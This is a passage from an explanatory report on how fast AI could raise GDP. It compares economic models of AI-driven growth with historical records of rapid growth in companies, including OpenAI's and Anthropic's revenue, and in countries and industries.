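The fifth step has the largest effect on the result. Let w be the share of all work done with AI, a the logarithmic productivity gain, u the fraction of AI work that is fully automated, n the number of new human tasks created for each automated one, and r the logarithmic rise in the cost of renting capital, which the model also determines. The parameter σ measures how readily customers switch towards cheaper tasks. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the rise in output per worker is:

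w·a + (1 − n)·u·w − (1 − σ)·u·w·a − (2/3)·σ·r

In the substantial scenario, w is 0.12, a is 0.45, u is 0.75, n is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and r is 0.045. The first term, the direct productivity gain, is 0.054. The second term, 0.068, is the output from the machines that take over human tasks. The third subtracts 0.020 because cheaper tasks lose some of their share of spending, as with the falling prices described above. The last subtracts 0.015 because capital becomes more expensive. The sum is about 0.086, or 9% more output, close to the 8.3% that Korinek and colleagues obtain from the full model, which also includes unemployment.

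| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could affect, share of all work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI, share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Work done with AI, share of cognitive work | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Fraction of AI work fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
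| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Apart from the number of new tasks, each input in the extreme column is at most about three times its counterpart in the modest column. But the inputs are multiplied together, so the product of reach, use and productivity gain is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario (0.24) as in the modest one (0.012). Someone who finds each extreme input only somewhat optimistic should find the combination much more optimistic.

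The starting values come from data. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of work in mid-2026, based largely on how people use Anthropic's Claude. They also estimate, based on Census Bureau surveys of firms, that people used AI for a tenth of that work. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

The 15.4% also applies to a single year. In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 40% higher than in mid-2026, which is average growth of about 10% a year. The final year is so fast because both the reach of AI and its use follow S-shaped curves. On those curves, the share of all work done with AI goes from about 3% at the start of 2027 to 7% in 2028, 17% in 2029 and 30% in 2030. The share can only double about once more before AI does all cognitive work, so the model gives no reason to expect growth of 15% to continue for long. The model stops in 2030, largely because it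 leaves out advances in robotics. (The paper measures growth in logarithms, so 15.4% is 16.6% by the ordinary definition.)

The assumption about capital is the most favourable to fast growth. The extreme scenario needs a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that the world market finances computing equipment and that builders can install it in a year or two. If power stations or chip factories took longer to build, GDP would rise less.

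Other assumptions lower the model's growth estimates. Even in the extreme scenario, AI-assisted research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and better ideas don't make further automation easier. Korinek and colleagues say their innovation effects are likely a lower bound. They list AI 2027 among the accounts that the extreme scenario most resembles, but growth in AI 2027 comes mainly from research that speeds up research and robots that build factories, and the model includes neither.

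A reader can put a story's figures into the formula. The paper does this with a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's abilities and use in 2030 give a result close to the substantial scenario. In AI 2027, AI does 25% of 2024's remote-work jobs by October 2027. If remote-work jobs make up between half and all of cognitive work, AI would be doing 8–16% of all work. With the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation and a productivity gain of about 80%, GDP would be 8–18% higher than without AI. Since AI had raised GDP only slightly by mid-2026, the implied growth is very roughly 7–14% a year.

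That estimate is probably too high, because it requires capital to grow 14–30% in little more than a year and the model leaves out construction delays. Still, it puts a number on "ballooning", and that number is well below the growth of the robot economy that follows.

### Two models with different starting points

In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Across many simulations with varying inputs, Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. These figures are differences between the two scenarios, so a reader has to add Tool World's growth rate to get Agent World's.

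Outcomes vary widely across the simulations behind these averages. A growth advantage of 3.8 points, compounded for twenty years, would make Agent World's economy about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's, but the report gives a figure of 3.6, probably because a few simulations in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger pull up the average. Research accounts for much of the difference in growth. Where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, the growth advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045, but in the Anthropic Institute's model research has little effect before 2030. The RAND simulations also assume that AI deployment succeeds without major transition costs or policy constraints, so they are a poor guide to a story with a lot of political conflict.

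Wachter and Wachter infer expected productivity gains from what companies spend, rather than by predicting AI capabilities. Companies add capital until the last dollar invested just pays for itself, so a surge in investment indicates how much more productive they expect that capital to become. To justify the spending expected through 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7. If nothing else changes, this would add 5 percentage points to GDP in total by 2030, a little over 1 point a year.

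Higher figures come from assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. The paper's abstract gives up to 58 points of extra growth by 2030, while its introduction gives about 40 for the same "singularity" scenario. Over four years, these totals work out to 9–12% of additional growth a year, similar to the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

The method depends on the companies' judgement, but the five firms may be wrong about demand, or they may be spending heavily because each fears falling behind the others. The 2027 spending figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, since no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Their 5 points are best read as the growth that would make current investment worthwhile. The 40 or 58 points depend on an assumed 50% probability, which the investment data cannot confirm.

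### What GDP leaves out

A story could be right about AI and still overstate GDP growth, because GDP misses some of what AI produces. For example, someone who prepares a tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300 gets the same return, but GDP falls by $300 unless the accountant finds other work. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to people's use of AI at home, which lies largely outside GDP.

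Quality changes are harder to account for, because real GDP depends on how statisticians measure prices. Suppose AI sales make up 0.1% of GDP and triple in a year. If statisticians record no change in price, AI adds 0.2 points to growth. If they accept the estimate that a given AI capability becomes fifty times cheaper each year, the quantity of AI work has risen 150-fold, and by the sector formula AI adds almost 15 points. That calculation values the whole increase at last year's prices, but hardly anyone would have bought so much AI work at those prices. Valued at this year's prices, the increase adds about 0.3 points. Plan A's 200-fold rise in real GDP comes with extreme deflation, so the figure could change greatly depending on which year's prices are used.

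Work that AI does inside the company that owns it may barely show up in GDP. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain runs 300,000 superhuman AI researchers at 60 times human speed, equivalent to at least 18 million people. At an assumed salary of $200,000 each, their work would be worth $3.6 trillion a year, about 11% of US GDP. But OpenBrain doesn't sell this research, and national accountants generally value research that a company does for itself at its cost, which here is mostly the computing bill. Any value beyond that cost enters GDP only when the company sells something the research made possible.

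## The fastest growth in company revenue on record

A fair record of company growth has to compare firms of similar starting size, because fast growth is harder for a large firm. To triple its sales, a company that sells $1 billion a year needs $2 billion in new sales, while one that sells $50 billion needs $100 billion, which is more than the size of most markets. The comparison also has to cover the same length of time, because many companies have doubled their sales in one year with a single product, but few large ones have done it two years in a row.

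Comparing revenue across decades requires converting it to the dollars of a single year. Google's 2005 revenue, for example, was about $6.1 billion, which is close to $10 billion at 2024 prices. Mergers can also distort the comparison, because two companies with sales of $10 billion each become one with $20 billion, even though customers have bought nothing extra. Restricting the comparison to one country keeps access to customers and capital roughly equal, but it can leave out companies that grew faster elsewhere.

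### The record before the AI developers

In October 2025, Epoch AI looked for US companies of the past fifty years that had grown as fast as OpenAI had or planned to. It excluded growth that came mainly from mergers. Epoch AI had no comprehensive database of company revenue, so it relied largely on three language models (GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), checked some of their answers by hand and asked readers to send in faster cases. The search may therefore have missed a faster case.

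Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, is missing from the list. It reported revenue of $13.3 billion in 1996 and $100.8 billion in 2000, faster growth than any Epoch AI found. But Enron booked the full value of the energy it traded as revenue, whereas a broker would have booked only its fee, which is a good reason to leave it out.

Epoch AI found four companies whose annual revenue grew from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion within three years. Moderna was the fastest. Sales of its Covid vaccine raised its revenue from about $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021. Cheniere Energy, which exports natural gas, did it between 2015 and 2018, during a gas boom. The other two were Uber (2014–2017) and Google (2002–2005). OpenAI passed $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI considered only Moderna's growth clearly faster than OpenAI's.

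The next tenfold rise has taken much longer. The table shows how long companies took to grow from about $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue, with the average yearly multiple for an exact tenfold increase. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the only foreign company that stood out in Epoch AI's search.

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Average yearly multiple |
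|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 | 1.58 |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 1.39 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 1.33 |
| Walmart | 9 | 1.29 |
| Google | 10 | 1.26 |

Growth in some years can be much faster than these averages. Nvidia took eight years, but almost all of its increase came in two of them, when revenue slightly more than doubled each year from a base of about $28 billion. A scenario that needs two years of very fast growth should therefore be compared with those two years, not with Nvidia's eight-year average.

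Apart from Nvidia, Epoch AI found only two companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion (in 2024 dollars). Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices jumped. Both companies' revenues levelled off and then declined over the next two years. Gilead's drug cured its patients, so each sale left fewer people to treat, and the gas prices that had raised Cheniere's revenue soon fell. Moderna's revenue also dropped steeply once demand for Covid vaccines faded.

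Google is the only one of the four early fast growers that later reached $100 billion in revenue. Its advertising business kept finding new customers, whereas growth driven by a pandemic or a price spike is temporary. The cause of a surge therefore gives some indication of whether it will continue.

Large companies may also be growing faster than they used to. Six of the seven US companies in the table reached $100 billion in the last fifteen years. This could be partly because the economy has grown, making $100 billion a smaller share of it. Epoch AI suggests that a share of GDP might be a better milestone than a fixed dollar amount.

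A list of record holders shows what is possible but not how often it happens. To judge that, investors use base rates, the share of companies in a group that have achieved a given result. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin et al., 2016), a Credit Suisse report, collects base rates for sales growth, profits and several other measures. It recommends combining the "inside view", based on the details of one company, with the "outside view", based on what happened to similar companies.

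The sales tables group companies by starting size. Larger companies tend to grow more slowly, and their growth rates vary less, so a rate that is good for a small company can be extraordinary for a large one. Mauboussin also examines how quickly results regress toward the mean, as exceptional years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Even the companies in the table above are outliers by this standard. The seven American ones multiplied their revenue by a median of about 1.3 a year on the way to $100 billion, and they are in the table because they succeeded.

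### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed the record

OpenAI's revenue grew at a steady rate after its first year of mass-market sales. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) uses a statistical model to identify a break in the trend at the end of 2023. Before the break, the run rate was growing at a pace of 13.8 times a year. From then until August 2025, it grew 3.2 times a year (90% interval: 3.0 to 3.4), from $2 billion to $13 billion.

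Anthropic grew faster still. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US regulators require before a public sale of shares. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its revenue figures are more trustworthy than a number leaked to a reporter. Anthropic's revenue in the table comes from two Financial Express summaries of the filing and its amendment, *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from estimates and press reports.

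| Revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.04 billion | $0.39 billion | $4.59 billion | $33.24 billion |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | $4 billion | $13 billion | $22.4 billion |

Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 9.4 in 2024 and by 11.9 in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it was about 13 times its level in the same months of 2025. Base rates suggest that the growth rate should instead have fallen as the company got larger.

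Moderna still holds the record for the fastest rise past $10 billion in annual revenue, which it reached one year after making less than $1 billion. Anthropic's record is for growth beyond $10 billion. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and more than seven times as much in the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, 11 times the 2025 figure. No company in Epoch AI's comparison grew nearly as fast from a similar size.

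OpenAI has set a less dramatic record. Its 2026 revenue had reached about $22.4 billion by the end of September, and two more months at an annual run rate of $50 billion would have added about $8.3 billion. The total by the end of November would therefore be roughly $31 billion, 2.4 times its revenue for all of 2025. This puts OpenAI alongside Nvidia, Gilead and Cheniere, which also more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion. OpenAI's multiple for the full year will probably be the highest of the four.

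Neither company has yet had $100 billion of revenue in a year, so the American record of seven years for growing to that level still stands. Anthropic is close on a run-rate basis. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, its run rate rose from about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 to about $81 billion on 31 October. It was $9 billion at the end of 2025.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, adds the two companies' run rates together, which removes the effect of customers moving between them.

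| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date, at a yearly pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

The last figure, 7.5, is an extrapolation. The combined run rate rose by a factor of 3.5 in the first months of 2026, and at that pace it would rise by a factor of 7.5 over twelve months.

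That pace did not continue. You and Bye noticed signs of a slowdown as early as August. The combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Quarterly revenue growth also slowed. In the table below, Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is its half-year revenue minus its second-quarter revenue. OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters come from FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026), and its third-quarter figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cites an unnamed person.

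| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion | – |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion | 75% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 48% |

Growth of 75% a quarter would multiply revenue by more than nine in a year, and 48% a quarter would multiply it by almost five. The most recent run rates show slower growth. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's was about $50 billion, for a combined total of around $131 billion, up 25% in the three months since the end of July. That pace would multiply revenue by about 2.4 in a year, which would still be extraordinary for companies of this size but is slower than in 2024.

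OpenAI accounts for much of the recent slowdown. It ended November with a run rate of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, Hindustan Times, 2026). They blamed the weak debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic's run rate, by contrast, rose 14% in October, after growing about 9% in August and September combined.

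Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about a trend, because AI revenue has grown in bursts before. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023 after it launched ChatGPT, and then slowed to threefold growth. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge could have a similar cause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and around then coding agents became good enough for many more customers to pay for them. If so, growth will slow as those customers finish adopting the agents, unless a later model becomes good enough for another kind of work, such as very large software projects or office tasks outside programming.

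### Run rates and unnamed sources

The 2026 run rates come from companies with a strong interest in looking large, because Anthropic sold shares to the public that year and OpenAI was raising money privately. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic regularly gives its run rate in announcements.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue provides a check on its reported run rates. The press reported a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, and the company reported $71 billion at the end of September. If both figures are a month's revenue times 12, Anthropic earned $5.4 billion in July and $5.9 billion in September. Its reported revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, which leaves $5.6 billion for August, a run rate of about $67.5 billion. This is between the July and September figures, so the run rates for this period seem to reflect real sales.

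OpenAI's measure is less straightforward. According to Hindustan Times, it combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent product usage. A burst of usage after a launch can quickly raise this figure, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $40 billion, while its run rate at the end of the quarter was nearly $50 billion. Growth during the quarter probably explains most of the gap, but OpenAI's definition of run rate may explain some.

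Reports from late September on OpenAI's annualized revenue differ by about $20 billion. The Financial Times, which FutureSearch cites, reported a run rate near $50 billion, while Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said in an interview that the company ended the quarter with close to $50 billion.

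Quarterly revenue also supports the lower number. A run rate of $70 billion means sales of $5.8 billion in September. Out of $10 billion for the quarter, that would leave $4.2 billion for July and August, or $2.1 billion a month. That is less than OpenAI earned in an average month of the second quarter, and it contradicts the run rate of more than $40 billion that Bloomberg reported in August. The $70 billion must therefore measure something else. It may include money that sales partners keep, or be a target for the end of the year, since OpenAI's projection for December was also $70 billion.

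### Cloud sales, suppliers and market share

Customers can buy AI models through their cloud accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic reports revenue from these sales gross, including the fee the cloud company keeps, while OpenAI reports it net of that fee, so their combined revenue mixes the two measures.

The mismatch matters more as cloud sales grow. They accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Fees to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion compared with the first half of 2025. Subtracting the fees would lower Anthropic's half-year revenue by roughly one-sixth, from $16.3 billion to about $13.5 billion.

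Counting revenue net instead of gross hardly changes Anthropic's growth. Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Its total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in the earlier period was only $120 million, so the net multiple must be between about 12 and 13. Booking revenue gross can determine whether Anthropic or OpenAI looks larger in a given month, but it can't account for Anthropic's record growth.

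Another doubt is that some of Anthropic's funding comes from its suppliers. Alongside its public share sale, Anthropic arranged a $26 billion private placement with business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic buys chips or computing power from many of these partners, so some of the money will return to them, an arrangement critics call circular.

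The investment becomes revenue for Anthropic's suppliers when Anthropic spends it on computers, but it is not part of Anthropic's own revenue. Circular funding therefore casts doubt on the growth figures of chipmakers and cloud companies more directly than on those of AI developers. Nvidia's revenue is an example, because some buyers of computing power, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on investors. But the cloud companies also buy from Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's revenue does come from its investors.

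Cheap capital could still inflate an AI developer's sales by letting it charge less than its service costs to run. Anthropic no longer seems to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents. Research and other costs exceeded the remainder, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

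OpenAI relies on investors far more. In the second quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion. If funding became scarce, OpenAI would have to raise prices or cut spending on new models, and either could slow its sales.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may also be short-lived. The company estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over nine months. These customers probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic could lose this revenue by enforcing its terms.

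Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue over the same nine months. Sacra, a data company, reports that the top five supplied 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers seems to be easing.

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic affects their individual records most. FutureSearch, citing Menlo, reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on AI fell from about 50% in 2023 to 27–29% in early 2026, while Anthropic became the leader in coding. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 12, but the two companies' combined revenue multiplied by only about 4. A forecast that applied Anthropic's growth rate to the whole market would have been too high by a factor of about three that year.

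Combined revenue still leaves out Google, Microsoft and the many firms that build products on top of AI models. Adding their sales would count some money twice, because many of those firms pay OpenAI or Anthropic for the models they use. Exponential View, a research newsletter that You and Bye cite, removed this double counting and estimated that the generative AI industry had a run rate of around $175 billion in June 2026. By late August its estimate was approaching $200 billion.

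## The fastest growth of countries and industries on record

An economy that doubles in seven years is among the fastest-growing on record, while the fastest-growing companies have doubled their revenue in months. The World Bank publishes yearly growth rates for most countries from 1960. The Penn World Table starts in 1950 and adjusts for price differences between countries, and the Maddison Project goes back centuries for some countries.

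These collections sometimes give different figures. China's official accounts, which the World Bank uses, imply growth per person of between 9% and 10% a year from 1991 to 2010. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) reports 8.6% for the same years, using a version of the Penn World Table. Our World in Data also warns that measured growth can change when a country moves its accounts to a new base year, because the weights given to different products change.

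The table below shows roughly the fastest growth since 1960 in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China over four lengths of time, based on official accounts. Other economies have grown faster at times, often because of oil, war or a change in accounting. The table also leaves out China's recoveries from slumps, including its growth of 17% in 1969 and 19% in 1970, after output fell in 1967 and 1968.

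| Length of time | Total GDP, growth per year | GDP per person, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 15% (China, 1984) | 14% (China, 1984) |
| Five years | 13% (Singapore, 1968–72) | 11% (Singapore, 1968–72; China, 1992–96) |
| Ten years | 11% (Taiwan, 1964–73; China, 2002–11) | 10% (China, 2002–11) |
| Thirty years | 10% (China, 1982–2011) | 9% (China, 1982–2011) |

The growth rates fall only slowly as the period gets longer. Thirty years of 10% growth multiplies an economy by about 17, so how long China's growth lasted is more remarkable than its best year.

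Pritchett and Summers list every episode since 1950 in which GDP per person grew by more than 6% a year for at least eight years. The next table shows the episodes for the same five economies. Their populations were growing too, and in each economy's best decade, total GDP grew by about 10% a year or more.

| Economy | Period | Growth per person, per year | Growth in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
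| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–82 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–91 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Singapore | 1968–80 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| China | 1977–91 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | Still under way when the data ended |

Growth slightly below these rates is more common. Werker (2012) searched World Bank data for 1960–2010 and found 33 episodes in which a country's total GDP grew by an average of at least 10% a year over eight years. *The Growth Report*, by the Commission on Growth and Development, lists 13 economies that have grown by an average of at least 7% a year for 25 years or more since 1950.

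### Why catch-up growth is fast and then fades

All five East Asian economies started far behind the richest countries, which gave them three sources of growth that a leading economy mostly lacks. The first is the borrowed technology that defines catch-up growth. In a simple model, a follower closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap each year:

growth per person = frontier growth + λ × ln(frontier income / own income)

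If the frontier grows 2% a year and λ is 0.04, a country with a tenth of the frontier's income grows at about 11% a year. By the time it has half the frontier's income, its growth has dropped to just under 5% because it has less left to copy, even though λ hasn't changed.

The growth from high investment fades in a similar way. A country that invests 40% of its GDP and has a capital stock worth twice its GDP adds 20% to that stock each year. If 5% wears out, capital grows 15%. Once the stock reaches four times GDP, the same investment rate adds only 10%, and capital grows 5%. If capital earns 40% of income and contributes to growth in proportion to that share, its contribution falls from 6 percentage points a year to 2.

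The third source is workers moving from farms to factories. Suppose a factory worker produces five times as much as a farm worker, and 70% of workers are on farms. Moving 2% of the workforce to factories each year raises total output by about 3.6% in the first year. When only 10% of workers remain on farms, the same movement adds about 1.7% and can continue for only five years.

*The Growth Report* finds much of this in its 13 economies: integration with the world economy, mobile labour, high saving and investment, and a capable government committed to growth. However, Jones and Olken's *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* finds that investment plays a negligible role in starting rapid growth, and that takeoffs coincide with large and steady expansions of trade. The two findings are compatible if trade and foreign methods start a boom and investment helps sustain it for decades.

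### How often growth takes off, and how long it lasts

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for the moments at which growth shifts upward. They took 110 countries with at least a million people and searched for accelerations starting between 1957 and 1992. To qualify, a country had to pass three tests:

- GDP per person grew by at least 3.5% a year over an eight-year window.
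- That rate was at least 2 percentage points higher than in the preceding window.
- Output afterwards exceeded its earlier peak, which rules out pure recoveries.

The search found 83 accelerations in 60 countries, so a typical country had about a 25% chance of one in any decade. On average, growth rose by 4.7 percentage points, which left output almost 40% higher at the end of the episode than it would otherwise have been.

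Hausmann and his co-authors could follow 69 of the episodes for roughly another decade. In 37, growth stayed at 2% a year or more. In 16 it was positive but slower, and in the other 16 output per person shrank. Economic reforms tended to precede the accelerations that lasted, while external shocks, such as a jump in export prices, tended to precede those that didn't. But most accelerations followed no obvious reform or political change, and most reforms weren't followed by an acceleration. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the analysis and found the results sensitive to the sample and measures used. The count is therefore more useful as a rough base rate than as a guide to what causes accelerations.

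The highest growth rate among the 83 is Haiti's, at 12.7% a year per person from 1990, but it is the least credible because that period included a military coup and an international trade embargo. The second highest is Botswana's, at 11.7% from 1969, when the country was beginning to mine diamonds.

The most informative entry for leading economies is the United States in 1961, where growth per person rose from 0.9% to 3.9% a year. That rise counts as an acceleration, but 3.9% is less than half of Japan's rate at the time. Canada, Australia and Britain also appear, all with rates below 4%.

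Pritchett and Summers compared each country's growth in one decade with its growth in the next and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.36. A country that grew 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade could expect to grow only 1 to 2 points faster than average in the next. Company sales show the same regression to the mean.

Their list of growth above 6% a year has 28 episodes, with a median length of nine years, though their method could not detect episodes shorter than eight years. Only South Korea's episode ending in 1982 and China's ending in 1991 were followed by even faster growth. Median growth after the episodes was 2.1% a year, close to the world average. Growth sometimes stopped abruptly, as in Brazil, where it averaged 5.2% a year per person from 1967 to 1980 and then almost nothing for 22 years.

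In 2014, Pritchett and Summers used the pattern to forecast China's growth. At the pace of the 2000s, GDP per person would have grown 9.7% a year, but one of their regressions predicted 5.0% for 2013–23. Official figures for that decade average between 5% and 6%, so the regression was far more accurate than extrapolation, though it used no information about Chinese policy, debt or demography.

Regression to the mean is limited evidence about AI scenarios because it describes how countries' growth rates move around a world average. It cannot show whether that average could rise, as it did during industrialisation.

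### Oil, rebounds and war

Several economies have grown much faster than China or Singapore ever did, for reasons that would be hard to repeat elsewhere. In the table, the figures for Azerbaijan and Bosnia come from a copy of the World Bank's growth series that the user bumbeishvili posted online. The others are rounded from national and World Bank accounts, some of which statisticians have revised several times.

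| Case | GDP growth | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea, 1997 | About 150% | New offshore oil fields |
| Guyana, 2020–24 | About 40% a year | New offshore oil fields |
| Azerbaijan, 2005–07 | 29% a year | Oil and gas exports |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1995–97 | 45% a year | Recovery from war |
| Libya, 2012 | Roughly 90–100% | Oil production restarting after civil war |
| Macao, 2023 | About 75–80% | Reopening after the pandemic |
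| United States, 1941–43 | About 18% a year | Mobilisation for war |

Oil can multiply a small country's GDP because a few offshore platforms may produce more than the rest of its economy. Guyana has around 800,000 people, and Equatorial Guinea had about half a million in the 1990s. Foreign companies brought the equipment, engineers and money, and the oil sold on world markets without much effect on its price. A large economy can't import most of its productive capacity this way, and if it increased its output of one product as steeply, the price would fall.

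These booms show that GDP can more than double in a year when a new sector is big compared with the existing economy. They end once the fields reach full production. Azerbaijan's growth dropped from 25% in 2007 to 5% in 2010 and almost zero in 2011. Pritchett and Summers leave Equatorial Guinea out of their calculations because it is small and often an extreme outlier.

Rebounds are weak evidence of how fast an economy can grow past its earlier peak, because they depend on capacity that already exists. An economy that loses half its output has to grow 100% to return to where it was, and it can do so quickly if the oil wells, hotels and skilled workers are still there. Macao's economy grew by three-quarters or more in 2023, after restrictions on travel from China had left its casinos almost empty, but it was still about a fifth smaller than in 2019.

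GDP can also jump for accounting reasons, without a matching rise in productivity. Ireland's rose by about 25% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. An AI company could similarly raise a country's GDP by moving its model weights or profits there.

The American war economy is the most relevant of these cases, because the United States was large and already a technological leader. Its real GDP rose by 17–19% in each of the three years from 1941 to 1943, or about 64% in total. Much of the increase came from putting idle people and machines to work. Unemployment was nearly 15% in 1940 and about 2% in 1943, millions of women took paid jobs, and factories added shifts. The government bought the output, so companies didn't have to find customers for it.

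An economy near full employment can't repeat this unless something else provides the equivalent of millions of extra workers. The wartime figures are also less certain than peacetime ones, because the government controlled many prices and was the only buyer of most weapons. Output fell by more than a tenth in 1946, when the wartime orders stopped.

### How fast industries have grown

Munitions output grew much faster than the war economy as a whole. The economist Raymond Goldsmith estimated in 1946 that US output of combat munitions grew 25-fold in constant prices, from $1.5 billion in 1940 to $38 billion in 1943.

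Money values are a doubtful measure of weapons production, so physical counts are a useful check. US factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 86,000 in 1943, about 14 times as many. The count understates the growth because the later planes included many more heavy bombers.

| Industry | Period | Measure of real output | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US munitions | 1940–43 | Value at constant prices | 2.9 |
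| US military aircraft | 1940–43 | Number of planes | 2.4 |
| US cars | 1900–10 | Number of cars | 1.5 |
| US business purchases of computers | 1995–2000 | Spending adjusted for price and quality | 1.4 |

The munitions industry could nearly triple every year because it took over factories from other industries. Car makers stopped producing for civilians in early 1942 and used their plants to make tanks, engines and aircraft parts. Part of the growth in munitions output therefore replaced production of cars and other consumer goods, and GDP grew far more slowly than munitions output did.

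American car production grew by nearly 50% a year for a decade in peacetime. Factories built about 4,200 cars in 1900 and 181,000 in 1910, 43 times as many. Like the AI developers, the industry started from almost nothing.

Real output of computers grew much faster than sales. In the late 1990s, American businesses increased their spending on computers by roughly 10% a year, a fairly ordinary rate for an industry, while official price indexes for a machine of given quality fell by more than 20% a year. Dividing 1.10 by 0.77 gives real growth of about 43% a year, four times the growth in spending.

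Computers still had a limited direct effect on GDP. Businesses spent about $100 billion on them in 2000, or 1% of US GDP, so 40% real growth in that spending added about 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth. The $100 billion includes imported machines, which don't count toward US GDP.

### The frontier and the world as a whole

Output per person at the economic frontier has grown slowly and steadily. In the US, it has grown by 1.7% a year since 1820 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Total growth was higher in the nineteenth century because the population was growing faster, by 2.9% a year in the 1820s compared with 0.7% in the 2010s. With growth per person constant at 1.7%, the slowdown in population growth alone would lower total growth from about 4.6% to 2.4%.

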